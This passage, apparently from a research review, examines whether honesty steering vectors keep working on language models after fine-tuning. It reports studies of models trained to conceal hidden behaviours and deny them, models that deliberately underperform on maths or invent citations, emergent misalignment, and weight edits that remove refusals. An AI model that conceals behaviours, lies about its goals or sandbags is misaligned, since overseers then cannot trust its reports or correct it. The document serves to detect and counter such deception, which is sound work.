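Fine-tuning might rotate the honesty direction, the line along which honest and dishonest activations differ. Let u be the old direction and w the new one, both unit vectors, with cosine similarity c. Pushing an activation α units along u moves it only αc units along w. The rest of the push, of size α√(1 − c²), is perpendicular to w, so it does nothing for honesty but can still damage the text.

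The earlier log-odds model then becomes

logit P(honest) = b + kαc − e

The table uses the same invented values as before (b = 3, k = 1.5, e = 6) and α = 4, the strength that cancelled the order to lie.

| Cosine c | Honest answers at α = 4 | Sideways push at α = 4 | Strength needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.5 | 8 |
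| 0.2 | 14% | 3.9 | 20 |
| 0 | 5% | 4 | No strength is enough |

If fine-tuning has rotated the model's honesty direction only slightly, the old vector loses little of its effect, and extra strength makes up the loss. At a cosine of 0.5 between the old vector and the new direction, the builder needs twice the strength to get the same push of 4 along the new direction. The vector then also pushes 6.9 perpendicular to it, and the doubled strength would probably exceed the coherence limit.

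Fine-tuning can also disrupt gated steering, which uses the old direction to decide which tokens to steer. If fine-tuning rotates the direction or shifts all activations along it, the old boundary may no longer separate honest from dishonest tokens. The method could then fail to steer during a lie, or steer ordinary text.

The other failure is rerouting, where the honesty direction stays where it was but the new dishonesty works through other directions. In the earlier split of e into a part along the honesty direction (e₁) and a part elsewhere (e₂), fine-tuning would raise only e₂. For example, a model might learn to answer one question with a fixed denial, and produce it with activations that still look honest when measured along the old vector.

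Lee and colleagues (2024) found that preference training made a model less toxic without removing the vectors that promote toxic text (summarised in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). The model learned offsets that bypass those vectors. Fine-tuning could bypass an honesty direction in the same way.

Comparing the old direction with a newly extracted one can reveal rotation but not rerouting. A successful steering test is evidence against severe cases of either, but it can't rule out a moderate rotation, because steering that is stronger than necessary will still work after one.

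### A model made broadly misaligned

Herbster and colleagues directly tested an old vector on later checkpoints in two experiments. The first looked at emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, then used the two gated rules to steer it with the honesty vector from the original model.

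| Model | MASK honesty | Misaligned-answer rate | Mean alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 46.2% | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned, with StTP | 79.4% | 24.2 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, with StMP | 74.6% | 20.8 | 60.6 |

With the old vector, the fine-tuned model scored well above the unsteered original on MASK. It also came within two points of the steered original's scores, which are the fairer comparison (81.2% with StTP and 75.5% with StMP). The unsteered original's score differs by almost three points between the two tests (53.6% and 56.3%), so gaps this small are weak evidence of a real difference.

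Another way to measure preservation is by how much steering reduced the number of responses not counted as honest. With StTP, the reduction was about 59% on the original model and 62% on the fine-tuned one, so by this measure fine-tuning did not weaken the vector.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction, but their result rules out a severe rotation and not a moderate one. They infer their conclusion from the steering's success and don't report the cosine between the old direction and a new one. For both rules, they also steered at the highest strength they had tried. In the invented example above, a builder who steered at α = 8 would get 95% honesty even if the cosine had dropped to 0.5.

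The evidence against rerouting is weaker, because most of the dishonesty that steering corrected existed before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the MASK score by only ten points. If the vector had not affected the added dishonesty, the fine-tuned model steered with StTP should have scored about ten points below the steered original model, or roughly 71%. It scored 79.4%, so the vector probably corrected most of the added dishonesty too.

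Emergent misalignment may also be an unusually easy case. Herbster and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that different harmful datasets produced similar linear representations of misalignment, and that a single direction could both induce and remove it. Other kinds of fine-tuning may have effects spread across more directions.

Steering improved the model's general behaviour much less. It cut the rate of misaligned answers by 41% with StTP and 49% with StMP, and recovered less than a third of the lost alignment score. One likely reason is that bad advice need not be a lie. If fine-tuning has led a model to represent a reckless investment as a good one, the model will recommend it even when answering honestly. An operator who wants to undo emergent misalignment therefore needs more than honesty steering.

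### Models trained to hide a behaviour

The second test used models that had learned to conceal a behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all.

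Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the assistant showed the behaviour. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess.

An automated system tried to extract confessions, and another model rewrote the confessions it obtained to remove the admission. Some models were trained only on the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning. Others were also trained against the original confessions, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which produced more persistent concealment.

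The benchmark then gives an investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, tools for questioning the target. The investigator ends by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right.

Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator answers steered with their old honesty vector. On the models trained with synthetic documents, the investigator then found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty steering. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their honesty steering lowered the investigator's success rate, which was 22.3% across all 56 models, compared with 35.5% with its ordinary chat tools.

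Reusing a vector from the original model appears to work better than extracting a new one after fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues computed a separate vector for each fine-tuned model, because the same contrast prompts produce different activation differences in models with different weights. Herbster and colleagues extracted theirs from the original model and got far better results.

However, the two vectors differ in much more than their source. Sheshadri and colleagues reused Wang and colleagues' single pair, a confession and a denial, and applied the vector at layer 40 instead of layer 26, with fixed steering instead of a gate. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the comparison shows only that a fresh vector can fail and an old one can work.

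Some of the harm came from false confessions. Models steered with Sheshadri and colleagues' vector often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these leads.

The discovery rate doesn't directly penalise false confessions, since the investigator can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Herbster and colleagues' high rate therefore shows that steering surfaced useful evidence, but not that everything the steered models admitted was true. Applying the same vector to an unmodified Llama and asking it about hidden behaviours would show how much the vector makes a model invent.

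The models in this test were also the easier half of the benchmark. The best tool that doesn't read or change the activations has another model write many varied text openings, which the target completes outside the usual chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, on models trained with synthetic documents, this tool reached 86.6% after supervised concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. The old honesty vector did about as well.

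On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool in the original benchmark beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Herbster and colleagues did not report results for these models. Honesty steering might well struggle with them, because most models trained on conversations didn't reliably confess even before their concealment training. They may have picked up the behaviour without believing that they have it. Such a model would be honest in denying the behaviour, and no honesty vector should be expected to change its answer.

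Both tests used fairly light fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, trained small adapters and left the original weights unchanged. Herbster and colleagues are about 60% confident that vectors from an aligned checkpoint survive realistic fine-tuning. They find the two successes encouraging but acknowledge that the changes to the model may have been small compared with those from a more involved post-training run. They are also unsure whether the direction would still work on a model that learned dishonesty through particular kinds of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards whatever outputs score well.

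### Directions that survive post-training and directions that don't

Du and colleagues studied a much larger change, from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to a finished assistant. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to label simple statements as true or false, such as statements about which country a city is in. They then took the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements as the truthfulness direction.

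The direction barely changed between the base model, an intermediate version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the finished assistant. A probe made on the base Llama classified the assistant's activations about as accurately as one made on the assistant, and their accuracy differed by less than four percentage points on six datasets.

Steering transferred just as well. Du and colleagues measured how far adding or subtracting the vector moved the model towards the opposite label, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. They did the same for refusal, using the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows the results for the finished Llama assistant.

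| Test | Assistant's own vector | Base model's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing true and false labels | 0.62–0.88 | 0.66–0.90 |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the refusal vector | 100% | 8% |
| Refusals of harmful requests after removing the refusal direction | 1% | 95% |

The base model's truthfulness vector worked as well as the assistant's own, but its refusal vector was nearly useless and had a very low cosine similarity with the assistant's. Du and colleagues argue that this is because the representation of truth forms mostly in pre-training, whereas post-training develops or alters the mechanism for refusing.

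Honesty could resemble either. Labelling statements as true or false tests whether the model knows the facts, which is closer to accuracy than to honesty. A vector made from a model disclosing or hiding its own mistakes depends partly on how the model treats facts, but also on how it behaves as an assistant, which post-training shapes. The truthfulness result is therefore encouraging for honesty steering but not conclusive.

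The refusal results also suggest that a vector works better when it comes from a checkpoint closer to the one it will steer. The refusal vector from the intermediate version made the finished assistant refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests to 36%. If honesty behaves like refusal, a developer should take the vector from the latest checkpoint that is still trustworthy rather than from the base model.

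Du and colleagues compared finished assistants with their base models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could be a harder test for honesty steering than supervised fine-tuning if a model earns high scores through deception, because training would reinforce whatever internal process produces the deception.

*A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Kannan, 2024) was an earlier attempt to follow honesty through training. Kannan fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, on trivia questions for 12,000 steps and extracted a new honesty vector at each of nine points. Kannan then added each vector directly to the training loss, which measures the model's error, so the experiment tested how training responded to steering at that point.

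Both models scored highest with the vectors from steps 3,600 and 9,600, and Kannan interprets these steps as critical periods for intervention. In GPT-2 Small, the score was 0.202 without steering and 0.579 with the vector from step 9,600. But the scoring gave full marks to any answer containing words such as "sorry" or "don't know", so a model could score well by apologising more. Kannan also never applied an old vector to a later checkpoint, so the study can't show how long a vector stays effective.

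### Reusing the old vector or extracting a new one

The main reason to extract a new vector is that it fits the model's current activations, but the main drawback is that extracting it relies on a model that may be dishonest.

In Herbster and colleagues' method, the model writes its own honest and dishonest answers. Suppose the fine-tuned model lies in a fraction q of the answers that are supposed to be honest. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ now stand for the average honest and dishonest activations, the difference between the two groups shrinks from μ⁺ − μ⁻ to

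(1 − q)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

If q is 0.5, the honesty part of the vector is half its proper size. Doubling the steering strength would restore it, but would also double anything else in the vector, such as the effect of the different wording in the two system prompts. As q approaches 1, the vector contains little except the effect of that wording.

The value of q depends on the topic. A model trained to deny a secret instruction, like one in Wang and colleagues' study, may still answer honestly about a bug in its code. Contrast data about ordinary mistakes could then produce a valid honesty vector, though steering with it might not stop the model from denying the secret instruction.

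Comparing the two checkpoints directly instead, by subtracting the suspect model's activations from the trusted model's, is risky. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows why. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A simple probe could tell their activations apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997.

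As a control, Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of models on random data that did not differ in honesty, and a probe separated those almost as well, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning changes the activations detectably whatever the training data contain. A probe that separates a trusted checkpoint from a suspect one may therefore be detecting only that they are different checkpoints, rather than a difference in honesty.

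The fingerprint and the honesty direction were mostly separate, with an average cosine similarity between 0.02 and 0.05. Two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. The separation wasn't complete, since removing the fingerprint direction raised the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of prediction error, by 4% to 23%.

The honesty direction in this study may have little to do with honesty. Zolfaghari calls the trained behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the models knew the right answers. When the questions were reworded, the probe's AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. Steering with the direction had small, inconsistent effects, and the text often degenerated into repetition at the strengths tested.

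If both sides of the contrast come from the same checkpoint, the fingerprint is present on both sides and mostly cancels. A developer could still have the trusted checkpoint write the honest and dishonest answers, then feed them to the suspect checkpoint and record its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar with their one fixed pair, which they gave to the fine-tuned models as input. Doing this with 50 good scenarios would give a vector that fits the suspect checkpoint without relying on it to write honest answers.

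The developer could then compare this vector with the old one. High cosine similarity would suggest that rotation is not a problem. Low similarity would be harder to interpret, because the suspect model might represent honesty differently or might only be processing the other model's text in an unusual way. Neither result would rule out rerouting on a subject the scenarios don't cover.

If someone the operator doesn't trust has lightly fine-tuned the model, the old vector is the better default, because both direct tests support it and it was made without using the suspect model. After extensive training that the developer controls and still trusts, making a new vector is probably worth the effort. The best experiment to inform this choice would steer one fine-tuned model with vectors from the old and new checkpoints, keeping the scenarios, layer and steering rule the same, but neither Herbster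 and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues ran it.

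## When steering is written into the weights and the model is then fine-tuned

Embedded steering is part of the weights, so later training can change it. Whether the edit survives matters most to companies that publish their models' weights, because they can't make users add a vector at run time, and many users will fine-tune the model.

### How a projection edit works

Each part of a layer adds its result to the residual stream through an output matrix, W. If z is the vector going into that matrix, the layer adds Wz. Let d be a steering direction scaled to length one. The amount of Wz that lies along d is dᵀWz, and removing it gives

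Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The right-hand side is a single matrix applied to z. A developer can compute that matrix once and store it in place of W, with no extra work at run time. A factor a, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove:

W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would add (5, 0). The component along d is 0.6 × 5 = 3. With a = 1, the layer adds (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along d. With a = 0.5, it adds (4.1, −1.2), which has a component of 1.5 along d. To clear the direction from the whole residual stream, the developer edits every matrix that writes to it: the token embeddings, the attention outputs and the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the direction.

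Unlike fixed steering, a projection edit multiplies each token's existing component along the honesty direction. In the earlier worked example, amplification with a = 1 would move the three tokens from −3, −0.2 and 3 to −6, −0.4 and 6, making the dishonest tokens more dishonest. Full removal would put all three at 0, erasing the difference between them. Moving every token towards honesty requires a constant term, which can be stored in a bias but not in a matrix, as Li and colleagues pointed out for their own method.

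A developer can also find the edit by training. NiklasTUM did this for Qwen by subtracting one adapter's weight changes from another's. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses the same kind of subtraction to reduce sycophancy.

### Training an honesty vector into the weights

Representation tuning is an early method made specifically for honesty. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, took an honesty vector from Llama-2-13b-chat, a model now several generations old, using statements labelled correctly under an honest persona and incorrectly under a dishonest one. Ackerman then fine-tuned the model so that its activations at layers 11 to 17 pointed more nearly along the vector v. The main training loss was

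loss = 0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

The first loss is 0 when the activation h points along v, 0.25 when the two are perpendicular, and 0.5 when they point in opposite directions. A second loss, with a lower weight, rewarded the correct answer and kept the text from degenerating.

The most relevant test used 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, such as a travel agent on commission whose customer asks about complaints against a resort. Two judge models compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's, in both orders, and Ackerman counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the tuned model more honest on 71% of prompts and the original on 19%, while GPT-4 did so on 76% and 10%. A model trained only to give the correct answers to the same true-or-false questions did not differ significantly from the original. Only the training on activations therefore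 carried over from true-or-false questions to prompts that gave the model a reason to lie.

The evidence that tuning beats run-time steering is weaker. Across 41 open-ended prompts, Claude judged the tuned model more honest on 51% and the steered one on 27%, but this gap could be due to chance. In Góral and colleagues' comparison on MASK, which used LoRRA, run-time steering did better.

Ackerman expected that writing the vector into the weights might make the honest behaviour more robust, but left tests against malicious prompts and opposing steering to future work. Ackerman also did not fine-tune the tuned models further. The tuned models seemed more sensitive than the original to small changes in the prompt, which suggests less robustness.

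### What later fine-tuning did to refusal and brevity edits

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of durability in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, though they tested refusal and brevity rather than honesty. They embedded one edit that stops a model from refusing harmful requests and another that shortens its answers into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They removed the refusal direction completely in the three Llama models and partially in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. The partial removal used a separate strength for each layer, chosen to suppress refusals while changing answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. They amplified the brevity direction, also with a separate strength for each layer.

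They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers the model writes during training. RLHF ran for about 420 steps on prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset.

Both datasets contained some pressure against the refusal edit, though neither was meant to undo the edits. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples (roughly 260) were refusals, so with 256 examples in each training step, the model saw about one refusal every four steps. In RLHF, the reward model gave low scores for complying with harmful requests. OpenOrca had few examples that directly opposed brevity.

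Glass and colleagues measured the refusal rate, R, on 100 harmful prompts and defined preservation as

preservation = (R_base − R_tuned) / (R_base − R_steered)

R_base is the rate before the edit, R_steered the rate just after it, and R_tuned the rate after further training. A value of 1 means that the whole effect survived, 0 means that the model went back to its original rate, and a negative value means that it went past it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the prompts before the edit, 1% after it and 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so its preservation is

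(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47

| Model | Refusals before edit | After edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | Preservation, supervised | Preservation, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
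| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid more than two-thirds of the refusal edit's effect on average, while RLHF left nearly all of it intact. This doesn't show that RLHF generally undoes less of an edit, because the two runs used different data and the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was ten times as high. RLHF also trains the model only on answers it writes itself, and a model that refuses 1% of the time produces very few refusals for the reward model to score highly.

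Brevity survived better under supervised fine-tuning, with a mean preservation of 0.73, but the models differed widely. All three Llama models kept the whole effect, while SOLAR lost all of it (−0.03) and Qwen lost most of it (0.29). Qwen's answers were already short, so its low figure comes from a change of only about ten tokens. SOLAR's result is harder to discount because it lost both edits.

As a control, Glass and colleagues gave the unedited models the same supervised fine-tuning, and the mean refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%. They take this as confirmation that the training actively reversed the edit, but four of the five models already refused at least 96% of the prompts, so their rates had almost no room to rise. The fifth, SOLAR, rose from 60% to 79%, so training on these data does make models more likely to refuse. That effect is too small to account for the whole recovery,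 because on the log-odds scale the unedited SOLAR rose by about 0.9 and the edited one by about 3.7. Fine-tuning seems to restore a suppressed behaviour much more easily than it strengthens an intact one.

### How behaviour can return while the edit stays

The obvious explanation is that training simply reversed the edit, and Glass and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly the output matrices write along d:

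ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖) / (‖dᵀW_base‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖)

The double bars stand for a vector's length. A ρ of 0 means the edit is intact, and a ρ of 1 means the matrices write along d as strongly as they did originally. The mean ρ was 0.004 across the 20 runs, and no run reached 0.02. A second measure, the share of the edit that the training update cancelled, never exceeded 0.79%. ρ did not correlate significantly with behavioural recovery.

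Training changed the matrices about 2.9 times as much along the direction d as along a random direction. The vector dᵀW determines which inputs make a matrix W write along d. In the models with full removal, the change to this vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the original vector. Training therefore caused some writing along d, but mostly in response to different inputs from those that originally produced it.

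A small invented example shows how refusal could return by another route. Suppose a later layer decides whether to refuse with the score

2 × (position along d) + 0 × (position along f)

where f is another direction that also carries some information about harm. A harmful request puts the activation at 3 along d and 1 along f, so the score is 6. After the edit the position along d is 0, and so is the score. Training can now raise the second weight from 0 to 6. The score returns to 6, although the edited matrices have not changed and nothing has moved along d.

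Glass and colleagues did not identify the mechanism at work in their models. They measured only the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks, so their measurements would not show a change in how later layers read the residual stream, like the one in the example.

Checking that the edit is still in the weights doesn't show that it still works. SOLAR had the largest reversal of any run, yet more than 99% of the edit remained in its weights. After fine-tuning, the model refused slightly more often than it had before the edit.

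### Does the finding carry over to honesty?

No published study seems to have put an honesty edit through the same procedure. The measure would be easy to adapt. Let H be the honesty rate under a fixed set of deceptive prompts:

preservation = (H_tuned − H_base) / (H_steered − H_base)

If an edit raises honesty from 30% to 75% and later fine-tuning lowers it to 60%, 30 of the 45 points gained remain, so preservation is 0.67. This figure can be misleading if the fine-tuning itself changes honesty. Suppose the same training would have raised the unedited model from 30% to 45%. The edit then accounts for only 15 of the 30 remaining points, and the corrected figure is 15/45, or 0.33. In Glass and colleagues' data, brevity appears to be fully preserved after RLHF, at 1.03, but RLHF also shortened the unedited models' answers, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. The edited models averaged 59.4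 tokens after RLHF, and the edit had originally shortened answers by 47.1 tokens, so the corrected figure is (95.9 − 59.4) / 47.1, or about 0.77.

The main reason to expect honesty edits to erode is that very little opposing data restored refusal. Ordinary training data could easily contain one deceptive or overconfident answer in a thousand. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing 1% harmful data into ordinary fine-tuning of an unsteered Qwen2.5-7B lowered its honesty score by 25%. Llama-3.1-8B was much less sensitive, and its deception rate rose only from 25.7% to 30.6% with 30% harmful data.

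Fine-tuning data needn't be harmful to have this effect. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on a subject often makes models invent answers to questions beyond their knowledge instead of admitting ignorance. The models still represented the limits of their knowledge, since probes could read them at every layer, and about 60 steps of honesty training restored much of the lost behaviour. If an honesty edit written into the weights wore off, a short round of honesty training afterwards might therefore restore it.

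The refusal edit, however, went against the models' earlier training, and the opposing examples returned them to their original behaviour. An honesty edit may be consistent with that training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned models such as Qwen3-32B on several honesty datasets and used Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, as a control. The models trained on Alpaca also scored high on honesty, so routine chat data may reinforce an honesty edit.

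Honest behaviour may also be more stable than deceptive behaviour. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) posed dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. They found that paraphrasing the question, resampling the answer or adding noise to the activations overturned deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. Fine-tuning would be more likely to make a model honest than deceptive if its effects were random, but they aren't, and even a little data that consistently rewards deception could overcome this tendency.

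The form of the edit may also matter. Both of Glass and colleagues' edits multiply an existing component, whereas an honesty edit would more likely be a constant shift or a trained adapter. They didn't vary the amount of opposing data, so we don't know whether 0.01% would have had a much smaller effect or 1% a much larger one.

The average of 0.31 is therefore a poor predictor of how well an honesty edit will last. The content of the later training data is probably the best guide. An edit should last fairly well through clean chat data and badly through data that rewards bluffing or concealment, though how much of it is lost could differ greatly between two models trained on the same data. Glass and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that adapters that change only part of the weights might do less damage than the full fine-tuning tested here. They warn that quantisation, which stores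 weights at lower precision to save memory, might also weaken an edit.

### Steering towards the bad trait during training

A developer who controls the later fine-tuning has another option, called preventative steering. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains, then removing it afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, write the modified activation as

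h̃ = h + εv

Here v is a difference-of-means vector for the trait, and ε is the strength.

A simplified example shows how adding a bad trait during training can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose a model starts at 0 along an "evil" direction and the training data pull it towards 5. Ordinary training moves it up by 5. If the developer adds 8 during training, the model starts at 8 instead, so training moves it down by 3 to match the data. When the developer then removes the added 8, the model is left at −3.

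Grant and colleagues found this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B, where training pushed activations further along the evil direction without the added vector but pushed them back with it. After training on intensely evil answers, the model scored 33 out of 100 for evil with preventative steering and 92 without it. A random vector of the same size gave almost no protection. The reversal explains only part of the protection, because removing the reversed component of the training signal weakened the protection without eliminating it.

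The method can also interfere with what the model is supposed to learn. When Grant and colleagues wrote the evil answers in capital letters, the undefended model used capitals for 99% of its text and the defended one for 51%. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found less interference when they taught the same model 1,000 recent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning brought its accuracy on those facts to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering strong enough to keep hallucination at its original level left accuracy at 79%, compared with 37% when they steered the model at run time after fine-tuning.

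For honesty, Wang and colleagues reversed the signs, training models on honest answers while steering them towards dishonesty. They expected the models to learn to compensate and then be especially honest once the steering stopped. The method did not seem to beat prompting, but they used the same single-pair vector as in their run-time tests, and a better one might have improved the result.

Wang and colleagues also didn't test the use of steering that matters most for durability, which is to stop a model from picking up a bad trait from data that teach it. They tried to get more honesty out of honest data. Chen and Arditi and Grant and colleagues tried the preventive use, but none of these researchers tested it for honesty, which would mean steering towards dishonesty during a fine-tune that might otherwise make the model less honest.

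Preventative steering would probably have side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding vectors for those traits. Hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above on every model, even at the highest steering strength. This result is weaker than Chen and Arditi's, perhaps partly because Tang and Murillo's team added the vector at one layer rather than at all of them.

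Preventative steering also changed how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench. Steering against hallucination cut the compliance rate from 61% to 22%, perhaps mostly by offsetting damage from the hallucination data, while steering against sycophancy raised it from 8.2% to 11.9%. Knowledge scores and coherence hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both changes. Each figure comes from a single run.

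Even if preventative steering protected honesty well, it would do so only while the developer runs the training, not when someone else fine-tunes published weights.

### Steering again after the effect has gone

If an embedded edit has worn off, the simplest remedy would be to steer along the same direction again. Glass and colleagues suspect this would fail, because the original direction may no longer control the behaviour if training has restored it through a different mechanism. They did not test this, and they list it as an open question.

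Whether they are right may depend on how the operator steers. They removed the refusal direction completely from the three Llama models, and after fine-tuning the matrices write along it at less than 2% of their original strength. Repeating the removal would take away almost nothing, so it would very probably fail. But adding or subtracting a vector moves activations along d whether or not the matrices write there, so it would fail only if training had also stopped later layers from reading d. In the invented refusal score, later layers still give d a weight of 2, so subtracting 3 along d would bring the score from 6 to 0, even though the refusal now depends on f.

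Fine-tuning a model with an honesty edit written into its weights could accidentally make the model resist that edit. When an edit already blocks a direction, the model can recover the behaviour only by other means. Yu and colleagues (2025), as Glass and colleagues summarise them, produce this kind of resistance on purpose. They train a model while simulating the removal of its refusal direction, and the model then keeps refusing when an attacker removes it. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector still worked on Llama models that had since been fine-tuned, which seems to count against the concern about honesty edits. But those models had no honesty edit in place during fine-tuning, so nothing forced the training to find a way around the honesty direction.

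A model that learned to deceive despite an embedded honesty edit might deceive in ways that the honesty vector no longer corrects. That would be worse than losing the edit, because the operator would also lack a working vector. A vector that the operator adds only after training avoids this risk, because the model never trains against it. Glass and colleagues also prefer run-time steering when it is available, since the operator can compute a new vector after each fine-tune.

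One experiment could help explain why honesty falls back after fine-tuning. Researchers would embed an honesty edit, fine-tune the model until its honesty fell back, and then add the original vector at run time, both to this model and to a copy that had the same fine-tuning but never had the edit. If the vector restored honesty only in the copy, the edited model had probably learned to work around the edit during fine-tuning. Steering the edited model with a newly extracted vector would then show whether honesty had moved to another direction that steering could still reach.

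## How to check that a measured gain is honesty and that it lasts

An honesty rate can rise for reasons unrelated to honesty, and a real gain can disappear after the next fine-tune. A developer can catch most of these problems by checking what the model believes, testing whether something simpler than the honesty vector explains the gain, and repeating that test on a later checkpoint.

### Checking that the model knows the truth

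A false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Without checking what the model believes, a developer may blame steering for failing to correct a sincere mistake, or credit it with restoring honesty when it has only disrupted an automatic response.

For ordinary facts, the developer can ask the question neutrally, as MASK does. In their Harm Pressure setting, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to the neutral version of each question and kept the questions that the model got right at least 75% of the time. A model guessing between two options would pass this filter about 2% of the time. The researchers then counted the model as honest on a question if pressure lowered its accuracy by no more than 20 percentage points.

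Researchers can more easily establish that a model knows a fact when the prompt states it, as in Herbster and colleagues' scenarios about a model's own mistakes, because a model will normally accept plausible information in its prompt. Role-play instructions are less reliable for this purpose because the model may sincerely adopt the role's false belief.

A neutral question is not enough to show what a model trained to lie believes, since the training may have changed its neutral answers too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of open-weight models that other researchers had trained to deceive or conceal. In most families, they found little evidence that the models believed anything different from what they said. The researchers who created three of the families, including AuditBench, had checked only that the intended behaviour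 appeared.

So although Herbster and colleagues' vector helped an investigator find hidden behaviours on AuditBench, it may not have stopped the models from lying. The Institute's researchers also found that an unmodified Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions in three datasets. A confession from a steered Llama is therefore weak evidence unless the unmodified model confesses much less often.

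To get better test cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They described a hidden behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, had another model make small corrections, and trained on the responses without the system prompt. One model believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and a third invents citations about AI safety.

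The researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But a model could learn to write such reasoning by rote, so they also gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief was relevant but not asked about. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model that had only learned to deny knowing the speaker's gender would not be expected to favor the feminine form.

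The models trained to believe in a particular gender acted on that belief in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Even a model that fully held the belief would not score 100%, because it could complete many of the tasks without using the belief.

This method leaves out the most deeply hidden lies, because a researcher must find a model's hidden belief somewhere to prove that the model is lying. All 13 models reveal their beliefs in their reasoning, and a model that didn't might respond differently to steering.

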